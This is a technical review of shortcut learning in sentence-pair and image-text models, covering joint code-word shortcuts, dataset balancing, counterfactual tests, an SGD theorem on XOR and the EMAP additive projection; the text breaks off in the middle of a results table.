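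The estimates for individual models look unstable. On MMMU, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had the highest estimated cross-modal ability of all 24 models, 4.0, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro had 2.8. On SEED-Bench, the estimate for Flash-8B was 0. A comparison with people also gives little support. Crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with both parts and with each part alone. The correlation between b<sub>cross</sub> and how much the workers gained from having both parts instead of the better single part was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.09 on MMMU and −0.15 on MathVista. The last two figures are weak evidence, because even with both parts the workers got only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions right.

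Uebayashi and colleagues define a shortcut question as one that a model can solve from a single part of the input, so they did not check their cross-modal questions for joint shortcuts. Their method could even favor questions that have them. Take "Is there a fork in the picture?" with a photo of a plate on a table. Without the image, a model has to guess, and without the question, "yes" has no meaning. A model that answers this question "yes" whenever the photo shows a plate, without checking for a fork, still gains a lot from having both parts, which raises b<sub>cross</sub>.

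Human labels do not solve this problem. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks using only one part of the input. A question counted as "synergistic" if most people failed with either part alone but most had succeeded with both. The fork question would get this label too. M3IRT's classification into four types agreed with the human labels for 55.8% of the questions, and Zhang and colleagues' own method agreed for 61.3%. LSMI, which estimates synergy for single examples, agreed for only 34.6% when used alone, while random guessing would agree for 25%. These figures measure how well the methods recognize questions that need both parts, not whether answering them requires reasoning.

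Even when a benchmark requires both image and text by design, a model's score doesn't show how it combined them. *MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 974 items in which image and text contribute different clues, for instance by asking a model to apply a written rule to a scene. On a selection of 100 of these, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 81% and GPT-5.2 scored 70%. Those models are about a year old, but the same limitation would apply to a higher score from a newer one.

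A direct check could build on *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), which recommends training a model on part of a benchmark's text, without images, and testing it on the rest. Training this way raised a small language model's accuracy on VSI-Bench by 17.9 points. Giving a simple classifier question words and object names instead would extend the test to joint shortcuts, much like Dancette and colleagues' rules. The main obstacle is the size of the dataset. Dancette and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of training examples and required a combination to occur about eight times, but Uebayashi and colleagues' MMMU set has 900 questions, so few specific combinations would occur often enough. The rules would have to come from a larger dataset with similar questions.

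## When a joint pattern is a shortcut and when it is the task

Natural language inference is itself a joint pattern, since the label names a relation between two sentences. Evidence that a label depends on both parts, or that a model uses both, is therefore as compatible with real inference as with a shortcut. Comparisons like those in the test set of Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, make the problem plain:

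| Premise | "The man is less cheerful than the woman" | "The woman is less cheerful than the man" |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is more cheerful than the man | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The man is more cheerful than the woman | Contradiction | Entailment |

If the four pairs are equally common, neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. This XOR pattern has the same statistics as a two-label code, but here a model that gets the labels right is doing inference.

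Researchers have also disagreed over time about which joint features are legitimate. When Bowman and colleagues introduced SNLI, one of their baseline classifiers had a feature for each pair of words across the two sentences, and for each pair of two-word phrases, as long as the parts of speech matched. Adding the phrase pairs raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 78.2%, which they took as a sign that it was learning structures such as negation. After 100 training examples, one of its top features was "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, which predicts entailment because most of the scenes are outdoors. Seven years later, Friedman and colleagues searched the same dataset for word pairs across the two sentences and called them shortcuts.

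### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict criterion. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious:

1. The meaning of a text comes from combining many pieces, and each piece alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole.
2. A competent reader therefore doesn't infer the label from one word. "Amazing" can occur in a negated sentence, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark.
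3. If a word does predict the label in a dataset, the reason is something other than how words combine, such as how often reviewers use the word or what habits the annotators had.
4. A model can exploit this correlation without combining anything, so its score no longer measures understanding.
5. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore contain no such correlation.

A task is a competency problem if, for every feature x<sub>i</sub>, every label y has the same probability p(y | x<sub>i</sub>). That probability is 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three.

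Line 3 is easy to accept for NLI, where "sleeping" should not predict a contradiction. It is harder to accept for movie reviews, where "amazing" predicts a positive review partly because of its meaning. Gardner and colleagues concede that a system built to classify reviews should use this correlation, and that it is a problem only if the aim is to test understanding. So even this criterion depends on what the dataset is for.

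The definition also doesn't rule out joint shortcuts. In the nine code-word pairs of Feng and colleagues, each code word occurs equally often with every label, so the dataset is a perfect competency problem. A model can still solve it by memorizing the label of each pair.

**How bias arises.** Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as rejection sampling. Suppose a person draws examples from a source in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whenever a negative review contains the word, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Out of 100 reviews with "amazing", all 50 positive ones survive but only 50(1 − r) of the negative ones do. The share of positive reviews among those that remain is

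p(y | x) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5, and 91% when r = 0.9. The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles the biases found in real datasets, not that annotators think like this.

**The test.** To find biased words, they compare the observed share p̂ of a label among the n occurrences of a word with the share p<sub>0</sub> expected without bias:

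z = (p̂ − p<sub>0</sub>) / √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / n)

They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 1%, corrected for the number of words, which puts the threshold at a z-score of about 5. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time crosses that threshold after about 1,230 occurrences. The test found many more biased words than earlier rankings by strength of association did. These include "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

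But z measures how certain a bias is, not how large it is. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) finds "nobody" in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples in the SNLI training set, which gives a z of about 68. A word that has the same label in 40% of its examples would reach 45 if it appeared in 100,000 of them, although it is a far weaker clue to the label.

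Gardner and colleagues therefore also checked whether models respond to these words. They gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For the 50 words with the highest z for a label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 points higher than for the 50 words with the lowest z. Such inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

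The formula works for any yes/no feature, including joint ones. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) applied it to word overlap and the ratio of the sentences' lengths, as well as to words and phrases. They generated new examples with a language model and filtered out those that contained the most biased features. Training BERT on one version of the resulting data raised its score on the hard subset of SNLI from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered its score on the full test set from 90.5% to 88.1%. On HANS, their best gain was 13.3 points.

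Filtering can help, but it is unclear what p<sub>0</sub> should be for joint features. Gardner and colleagues justify an even split for single words. Their argument doesn't extend to overlap, because the combination of the two sentences is supposed to carry information about the label. Wu and colleagues still assumed an even split, for a hand-picked list of features they considered independent of the task. *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset of financial texts, used their filter on hypotheses written by Llama. This reduced the z of "might" for the neutral label from 56.75 to 25.82, but overlap above 50% still had a z of 35.18 for entailment in the filtered data. Sentences that follow from a text tend to share words with it, so the overlap figure alone is no reason to remove anything.

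### The limits of dataset balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that Gardner and colleagues' reasoning doesn't stop at single words. Context can reverse the meaning of "amazing", but it can also reverse the meaning of "very good", as in "not very good". If that makes a correlation with one word spurious, it makes a correlation with a pair of words spurious too. Their example is a sentiment dataset with four training texts:

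| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| **very** | Positive | Negative |
| **not** | Negative | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the dataset is a competency problem. A model can get every label right either by learning that "not" reverses the adjective or by memorizing the four word pairs. Of the two test texts, a model that memorized the pairs gets "not very good" (negative) wrong, because it learned that "very good" is positive. It has to guess on "good" (positive), which contains no pair it has seen.

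This is the XOR table again, and the training data are equally consistent with both explanations. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn in XOR. One would have to add each of the four rows again with the opposite label, so every combination would occur once with each label. For the comparisons about cheerfulness, one would have to label each sentence pair once as an entailment and once as a contradiction.

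More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing all combinations of up to n features removes all signal for the task. Balancing only single words leaves shortcuts such as the memorized pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level in between removes all the shortcuts and keeps the task. No single level can work for all paired inputs, because a code and a real inference can both consist of exactly one feature from each part.

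They also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People usually leave much of the context unstated, and readers fill it in with what is normally true, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset in which gift recipients are happy and unhappy equally often would teach a model not to assume this. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where removing the association may be the goal. Otherwise, they would rather models abstain or request more information when the context is insufficient. A RoBERTa model they tried predicted with 99.99% confidence that a reviewer liked a film that "turned out different" from what the reviewer had expected.

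Real data are also hard to balance. Serrano and colleagues weighted the SNLI training examples so that thousands of words would be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. The average deviation from an even split fell from 5.7 to 4.0 points for single words, but rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases. Models trained on the weighted data still did better on examples where a word had its usual label. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the phrases reintroduced the bias. That is plausible, but many of the phrases were probably rare, and very uneven weights make rare phrases look unbalanced by chance. The phrases also consisted of neighboring words, so the result is only indirect evidence about word pairs split between premise and hypothesis.

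Editing examples by hand is another way to balance words. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, edits remove single-word bias if they change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions with passages, edits to the questions changed the label at close to that rate, and almost no words in the edited questions were associated with a label more than chance would explain. In a set of movie reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were no better balanced than the originals, because a word that survives such an edit is still biased, but toward the opposite label.

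### What changes the correct label

Another approach is to ask whether the correct label would change if the feature did. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "The pizza was amazing" in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" predict positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues' criterion does not distinguish between the two correlations. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label.

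Whether a word predicts the label is a separate question from whether changing the word would change the label. "Pizza" predicts the label because the reviewers happen to like pizza, even though the label is invariant to it. But suppose reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses it. Counting words cannot reveal which features have this effect. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlation cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

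A test for a joint shortcut has to consider the two features together. In Feng and colleagues' data, neither code word predicts the label on its own, so a search that starts from individually predictive features and then checks invariance would never find them. Together, the code words predict the label perfectly, but changing them doesn't affect whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the yes/no question of invariance with two probabilities:

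- **Probability of necessity:** Take an example that has the feature and the label, and replace the feature with something else that fits the context. How likely is the label to change?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** Take an example that has neither the feature nor the label, and add the feature. How likely is the label to appear?

A director's name in a movie review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant and a good model should ignore it. The word "not" in a hypothesis is often necessary for a contradiction, since removing it changes the label, but it is far from sufficient. A model therefore has to use "not" to do the task, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

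Word overlap is another necessary but insufficient feature. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word with one that has a different meaning usually breaks the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace words in a sample of 20 examples and labeled the results themselves. They estimate a necessity of 0.7 for overlap, 0.8 for negation and 0 for an exclamation mark pattern they had planted. With so few examples, the first two could easily be off by 0.2, but both are clearly above zero. Wu and colleagues had listed overlap as a task-independent feature.

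When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high overlap, with the labels balanced, it did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments. The same experiment with the exclamation marks showed no large difference. Removing information about overlap from a trained model's representations also lowered its accuracy on NLI, while removing information about exclamation marks did little harm. A model needs overlap for the task, so training should teach it to combine overlap with everything else that matters.

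### Opposite words, rackets and code words

For the premise "A man is reading" and the hypothesis "A woman is reading", changing "woman" to "man" turns a contradiction into an entailment. The mismatch between the two words is necessary for the contradiction here, but it isn't always sufficient, because a premise may mention two people. Friedman and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. Contradictions are much more common when the two words are aligned than when they merely both occur. A model that compares the subjects of the two sentences is therefore doing part of the task, while one that relies on the two words wherever they occur is using a shortcut.

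Even with aligned subjects, two sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, which neither sentence states. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which are contradictory only if both describe the same boat. They had workers describe a single photo so that this would usually be clear. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens without that assumption by pairing factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia that were often about something else. Of the pairs that a T5 model trained on SNLI labeled as contradictions, only 8.4% were. The test overstates the problem because it included only pairs that another NLI model had already labeled as entailments or contradictions. Still, a man in one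 text and a woman in another contradict each other in SNLI and usually don't in fact-checking, so the same learned rule can be correct for one task and a shortcut for the other.

If someone erases the racket from a photo of a tennis match, the net and court still show that the sport is tennis, and adding a racket to a photo of a soccer match doesn't make it tennis. By the two probabilities, then, the racket is close to irrelevant. That seems too harsh, because a racket is excellent evidence when the rest of the scene is hard to make out, and Schwartz and Stanovsky would want a model to use it as a fallback. Whether answering "tennis" because of a racket is a shortcut depends on whether the task is to give the most likely answer or to report what the image shows. Either way, a model that answers "tennis" when the question is about the soccer field in the background is wrong.

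**Code words.** If "entailment" has its ordinary meaning, swapping the code words changes nothing about the sentences, so both probabilities are zero. For someone who sees only the nine code-word pairs and their labels, however, the table is the task, and changing one code word always changes the label, so the necessity is 1. All the information-theoretic quantities are the same under both descriptions.

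### What to add to dataset statistics

If two labeling rules agree on every example in a dataset, no statistic computed from that dataset can show which rule is the intended one. That information has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a task statement precise enough to settle the label of an altered example. For SNLI, the statement would have to include the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Annotators need this assumption as much as models do. Chen and colleagues looked at SNLI examples that had each been relabeled by 100 people who weren't told to make it, and found that "neutral" was more often the majority label when it was unclear whether the sentences referred to the same thing.

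The other source is data in which the pattern and the task give different answers, like "not very good" in the sentiment example. Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons do this for opposite words. In SNLI, 61.2% of pairs with opposite words are contradictions, but a comparison that contains "more" and "less" can also be an entailment. InferSent, a neural network trained on SNLI, labeled almost all of these comparisons as contradictions and scored 50.35%. After training on SNLI and 40,000 comparisons, it got nearly all new comparisons right, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 85%. But the new comparisons followed the same templates, so the network may have learned a rule that works only for those templates.

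Such data also require a statement of the task, because someone has to decide which labels are correct. They should differ from ordinary examples as little as possible apart from the pattern. Joshi and colleagues measured reliance on overlap in two ways. RoBERTa scored 56.2% on the non-entailments in HANS, where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 93.6% on ordinary MNLI non-entailments with more than 80% overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives with the roles reversed, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the lower score. The MNLI score may be too high, because many of those examples probably contain a negation that gives the answer away.

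## Whether networks learn joint patterns in training

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a model trained on it never uses. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows this with a simple cue in language-model agents that learn when to call a tool through reinforcement learning. In the training prompts, a superficial cue tended to accompany one tool. When at least 80% of the training examples fit this pattern, the cue made the agents call a search tool for math problems. At 70% or less, the cue had little effect. The paper does not establish whether other cues have the same threshold.

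### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect whether a model uses a feature. Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it.

One experiment used generated data with two features, one of them correct 90% of the time. The other, the shortcut, was less predictive but was multiplied by a larger factor so that it took up more of the input. When the shortcut was correct 85% of the time and 64 times as large, neural networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and adding layers increased this bias. Linear models showed little of it. An image classifier likewise relied more on the color of a large circle than on the color of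 a smaller square, even when the square's color predicted the label better.

A shortcut's availability is hard to separate completely from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that measured availability rises with that correlation.

For joint patterns, availability also depends on how many inputs a model has to combine. Parity extends XOR to more bits, with a label of 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on data with five weak parity features, each correct 60% of the time, and one strong feature that was always correct. With 8,000 training examples, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had difficulty using the strong feature when it was spread over 10 or more bits, half of which counted toward the parity. When each weak feature depended on a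 single bit, they failed only when the strong feature was spread over 14 or more bits. This suggests that small joint patterns can keep networks from learning a larger one at least as well as single features can. But the larger weak features also added more random bits to the input, which may itself have made the problem harder.

### A theorem about XOR and a single feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a single feature can keep a network from learning XOR. Each input has d coordinates, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>d</sub>, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> differ and −1 if they match. The third coordinate, x<sub>3</sub>, equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and has the opposite value in the remaining examples (the minority group). The other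 coordinates are random. A model that uses only x<sub>3</sub> has an accuracy of 1 − λ, while one that has learned XOR is always right.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and replaces a negative sum with zero (ReLU). The second layer multiplies each result by an output weight and averages the products, and the sign of the average is the prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers by repeatedly drawing a batch of new examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error on them.

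Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on x<sub>3</sub> takes the same sign as its output weight, so that the neuron pushes the prediction towards x<sub>3</sub>.
2. The weights on x<sub>3</sub> then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, since neither x<sub>1</sub> nor x<sub>2</sub> is correlated with the label on its own. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is almost always x<sub>3</sub>.
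3. The last phase takes up most of the training. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly and with growing confidence, so they cause ever smaller adjustments. But these are also nearly all the examples from which it could have learned XOR. The weights on x<sub>3</sub> keep growing slowly, while those for XOR hardly grow at all.

The theorem is that, with high probability, accuracy approaches 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group as d increases. Margalit Glasgow worked out in 2024 how much training the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when x<sub>3</sub> carries no information, and the theorem holds after about that much training. So the network fails to learn XOR in that time because x<sub>3</sub> carries information, not because XOR is too hard.

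The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so in high dimensions exceptions to the shortcut become extremely rare, and a network that uses only x<sub>3</sub> is right on almost every training example. The result also covers only a limited amount of training and does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

If λ, the share of exceptions, stays constant as d grows, the first two phases are unchanged but the third differs. The misclassified minority examples push the weights on x<sub>3</sub> back down once the network relies too heavily on x<sub>3</sub>. The network's confidence then levels off at about 1 − λ. The majority examples still cause some weight updates, and the weights for XOR can grow.

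The evidence is preliminary. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough fraction λ of exceptions, the weights on x<sub>3</sub> rose and then fell, and several neurons began responding to XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, though some neurons still responded to x<sub>3</sub>. For a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive that the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR takes more than four times as long to catch up when only 1% are exceptions.

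### What carries over to joint shortcuts

In the theorem, XOR is the task and the single feature is the shortcut. The proof would be the same if XOR were a shortcut too. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is a code word in the premise, x<sub>2</sub> is a code word in the hypothesis, and x<sub>3</sub> is a giveaway phrase in the hypothesis. If the phrase predicts the label nearly all the time, the network learns the phrase and does not learn the XOR of the two code words, even though the XOR always predicts the label.

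An experiment by Kontras and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Each of two parts contains one bit, and the label is the XOR of the two bits. One part also contains a feature that is correlated with the label in training but not in the test. Once this correlation reached 0.6, ordinary training produced a model that scored no better than chance on the test, even though computing the XOR would have made every prediction correct.

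The theorem is less relevant to real sentence pairs. Models given only the SNLI hypotheses label about 67–72% of examples correctly, which leaves far too many exceptions for the theorem to apply. SNLI is more like the case with constant λ, where the network probably learns the joint pattern eventually. A pretrained language model also differs greatly from a two-layer network with random initial weights.

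The theorem also leaves out the meaning of the sentences, which would be a third and more complex pattern, so it cannot show whether a network that has learned the giveaway phrases would learn the code or the meaning next. *Complexity Matters* (2024) is more helpful here because both of its patterns can be joint. In one of its datasets, the shortcut is the parity of 4 bits and the task is the parity of 10. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar's summary of its findings, a network learns the task later when the shortcut is easier, and it retains the shortcut even after learning the task.

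### Removing one shortcut can expose another

A single-part shortcut can therefore hide a joint one. Suppose a test finds that a model ignores the code words, and the dataset's builders then balance the giveaway phrases across the labels. In the theorem's terms, this raises λ to 1/2, where x<sub>3</sub> is useless and the network learns XOR. The same architecture, trained on the balanced data, may rely on the code words, so the earlier test result no longer applies. The network could also learn the real task instead, if that is more available.

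Measuring availability doesn't avoid this problem. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that its availability measure cannot detect a shortcut that a network learns after another shortcut.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, provide direct evidence of such a shift. They built six two-label datasets of paired inputs, three with number sequences and three with sentences, and planted two cues in each. One was a single-part cue. For example, in pairs that test synonyms and antonyms, "What the group hate most is the sickness" became "What the group like most" in some entailments and "love most" in some non-entailments. The other was a joint cue, in which both sentences began with either "What we think" or "What we believe", and the two beginnings matched in entailments and differed in non-entailments. This XOR cue is a pure joint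 pattern if both beginnings are equally common with each label.

They then trained BERT with three methods for reducing reliance on a known cue, and applied them only to the single-part cue:

- Reweighting gives less weight to training examples whose label the cue already predicts.
- Product of experts multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a fixed predictor that uses the cue, so the model gains little from learning the cue itself.
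- Confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain when the cue gives the answer away.

Without these methods, 85–99% of BERT's predictions agreed with the single-part cue (50% would mean the cue had no influence). Reweighting and product of experts reduced this to 47–50%. The table shows how often the predictions agreed with the joint cue, along with ordinary BERT's accuracy on examples without either cue.

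| Task | Accuracy without cues | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 94.5% | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare two sums | 83.0% | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Check if a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 49.9% | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 67.6% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
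| Statements with "and" and "or" | 100% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 50.2% | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the joint cue in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but confidence regularization reduced reliance in three of the six.

The shift was most extreme in the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where BERT did no better than chance without cues. The three methods didn't help BERT learn these two tasks even when Ravichander and colleagues left the joint cue out of the data, so its only alternative was another shortcut. But the "and"/"or" task shows that a model can come to rely on the joint cue even when it can do the task. After reweighting, BERT's predictions agreed with the joint cue 90.4% of the time, which a test on examples without cues would have missed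 because BERT still got 99.7% of those right.

Filtering the data can also make networks rely more on the joint cue. On the synonym task, when some labels were wrong, removing every example with the single-part cue led to more reliance on the joint cue than any other method did.

Ravichander and colleagues planted both cues themselves, so their results show that such a shift can happen but not how common it is in real datasets. A larger model, DeBERTa, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding by Li and colleagues that reducing one shortcut makes models depend more on others.

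### How much synergy trained models capture

If joint patterns are generally harder to learn, trained models should capture less synergy than other kinds of information. To test this, Liang, Cheng and colleagues trained ten types of model that combine two inputs and applied their estimators to the models' predictions instead of the true labels. On average, the predictions contained 0.41 bits of redundant information, 0.37 bits of unique information and 0.21 bits of synergy. Models that multiply features of the two inputs captured the most synergy, 0.33 bits, compared with 0.09 for additive models.

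The low average may partly reflect the estimators, which underestimated synergy in artificial data. The models' accuracy is less clear evidence. It averaged 68% on datasets designed to require synergy, the same as on those designed to require unique information, and 73% on redundant ones. Additive models reached 66% on the synergy data, so its labels were not a pure joint pattern like XOR.

*MIBench*, the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, compares questions that depend mainly on the image, mainly on the text, or on both. Most of the open models did worst on questions that need both. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, scored 61% on these, 68% on image questions and 73% on text questions. Most of the closed models did not follow this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 81% on questions that need both and 72% on image questions. The three groups contain different tasks, and the image questions came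 with extra text that was sometimes misleading, so the scores don't isolate the difficulty of combining inputs. They do suggest that strong models can combine image and text on at least some tasks.

Scarce training examples can also keep a model from learning a joint pattern. In the experiment by Kontras and colleagues where only 10% of the examples required XOR, those examples produced the strongest training signal of any group, and the other examples did not interfere with it. The model memorized them, so its accuracy rose on the XOR examples in the training data but stayed at chance on new ones. This mechanism differs from the one in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, where memorization is impossible because every batch is new. Single-part cues also did not compete directly with the XOR pattern, because each example contained only one or the other.

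Kontras and colleagues' remedy, SynIB, replaces some features of one part with noise during training and penalizes the model if it remains confident. This raised accuracy on new XOR examples from 50% to 89%. On a sarcasm dataset, it improved accuracy by 7.8 points over the best alternative on examples that every single-part model got wrong. But a model that uses a two-part code also becomes uncertain when one code word is missing, so the penalty would encourage a joint shortcut as much as real reasoning.

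### Why code words may be easier to learn than meaning

In the planted-code design where 30% of the examples carry a code, a model that uses the code and otherwise guesses gets 53% right, far less than a model that understands the sentences. The code is less predictive than meaning over the whole dataset, but it may be much easier for a network to extract. If SNLI's 550,152 training pairs were marked this way, each of the nine pairs of code words would occur about 18,000 times, always in the same form and with the same label. A network could memorize the nine pairs without learning the formula behind them. By contrast, the meaning of a sentence depends on many words at once, and most combinations of words are rare.

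Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers learn interactions among few words before interactions among many. A model might therefore plausibly learn a two-word code before sentence meaning. But their transformers learned from ordinary text without labels. A model like BERT has already had that kind of training when it starts learning NLI, so it begins with some knowledge of what the sentences mean and none of the code. Pretraining could therefore make meaning easier for the model to use than the code.

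Experiments with planted cues show that models can learn patterns that combine two cues, though not always easily. Bastings and colleagues' models learned a two-token pattern almost perfectly, but both tokens were in the same text. Walmer and colleagues' models generally learned to require a cue in both the image and the question only after a change to the training data.

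## Measuring how far a trained model relies on combinations

Comparing a trained model with an additive model trained on the same data is a common way to check whether it uses combinations, but the comparison can mislead. A neural network may beat a linear additive model only because it processes each part better. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) proposes a test that needs only the trained model. The test, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces the model's scores with the closest scores an additive model could produce. If accuracy falls, the model was getting some examples right by using interactions.

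### The additive projection

EMAP needs a trained model and N test examples:

1. Combine every first part with every second part and run the model on all N² pairs. Keep its score for each label, before any conversion to probabilities.
2. For each first part, average the scores over all N second parts.
3. For each second part, average the scores over all N first parts.
4. Average all N² scores to get the grand mean.
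5. Give each original example a new score for each label: the average for its first part, plus the average for its second part, minus the grand mean.
6. Compare the accuracy of the new scores with that of the old ones.

For a text and an image, the new score is the text average plus the image average minus the grand mean. Both averages include the grand mean, which is the model's average score for that label, so their sum counts it twice. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the grand mean, but the algorithm has the correct minus.) If a model is additive, with scores g(a) + h(b), the two averages add up to g(a) + h(b) plus the grand mean. Subtracting the grand mean gives back the original scores, so the projection doesn't change them.

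The nine code-word pairs show what happens to a pure joint pattern. Suppose a model has memorized them and gives a score of 1 to the correct label and 0 to the others. For premise word A and hypothesis word B, the calculation is:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for premise word A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average for hypothesis word B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
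| Grand mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Projected score | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every average is 1/3 because each code word occurs once with each label. The other eight pairs give the same result, so the three labels always tie and accuracy falls from 100% to chance level (33.3%).

Removing other interactions changes the scores but not the answers. In an example by Hessel and Lee, a model that uses interactions gives three text-image pairs the scores −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7, where a positive score means "yes". The projected scores are −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5, so the answers stay the same. The same is true of AND, whose scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 become −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. A cutoff of 0.5 still separates the last case from the rest.

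When each part is a single bit, an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labeling rules, all except XOR and its opposite. Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random logical rules with three bits per part, and additive models could not fully reproduce any of them. The projection should therefore usually lower accuracy for a complicated joint rule, even if it does not for a simple one like AND.

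### What the projection found

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on artificial data that require an interaction. They drew two random vectors of 100 numbers and set the label to 1 if their dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) was positive and 0 if it was negative. They discarded pairs with a dot product close to zero, then converted the vectors into 2,000 "visual" and 1,000 "textual" features by random linear mixing. A neural network scored 99.0% before the projection and 53.8% after it. A support vector machine that can multiply features fell from 99.6% to 49.4%, while a linear model scored 52.8% both times. The test set had only 500 examples, so none of the low scores is clearly different from 50%.

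The projection also greatly lowered accuracy on visual question answering. LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2, where always giving the most common answer scores 23.4%. On GQA, another dataset designed to require both parts, it fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. LXMERT was therefore using interactions for many of its correct answers. It may also have used both parts for some of the remaining 40.5%, because an additive model can apply some rules that need both, such as the one about rackets and tennis.

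The results were very different on seven tasks that used social media posts and had not been balanced to require both parts. The table compares a linear additive model with the best model that can use interactions, before and after the projection. The measures vary by task, but higher is always better.

| Task | Linear model | Best model with interactions | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, intent of the post | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
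| Instagram, semiotic relation of text and image | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
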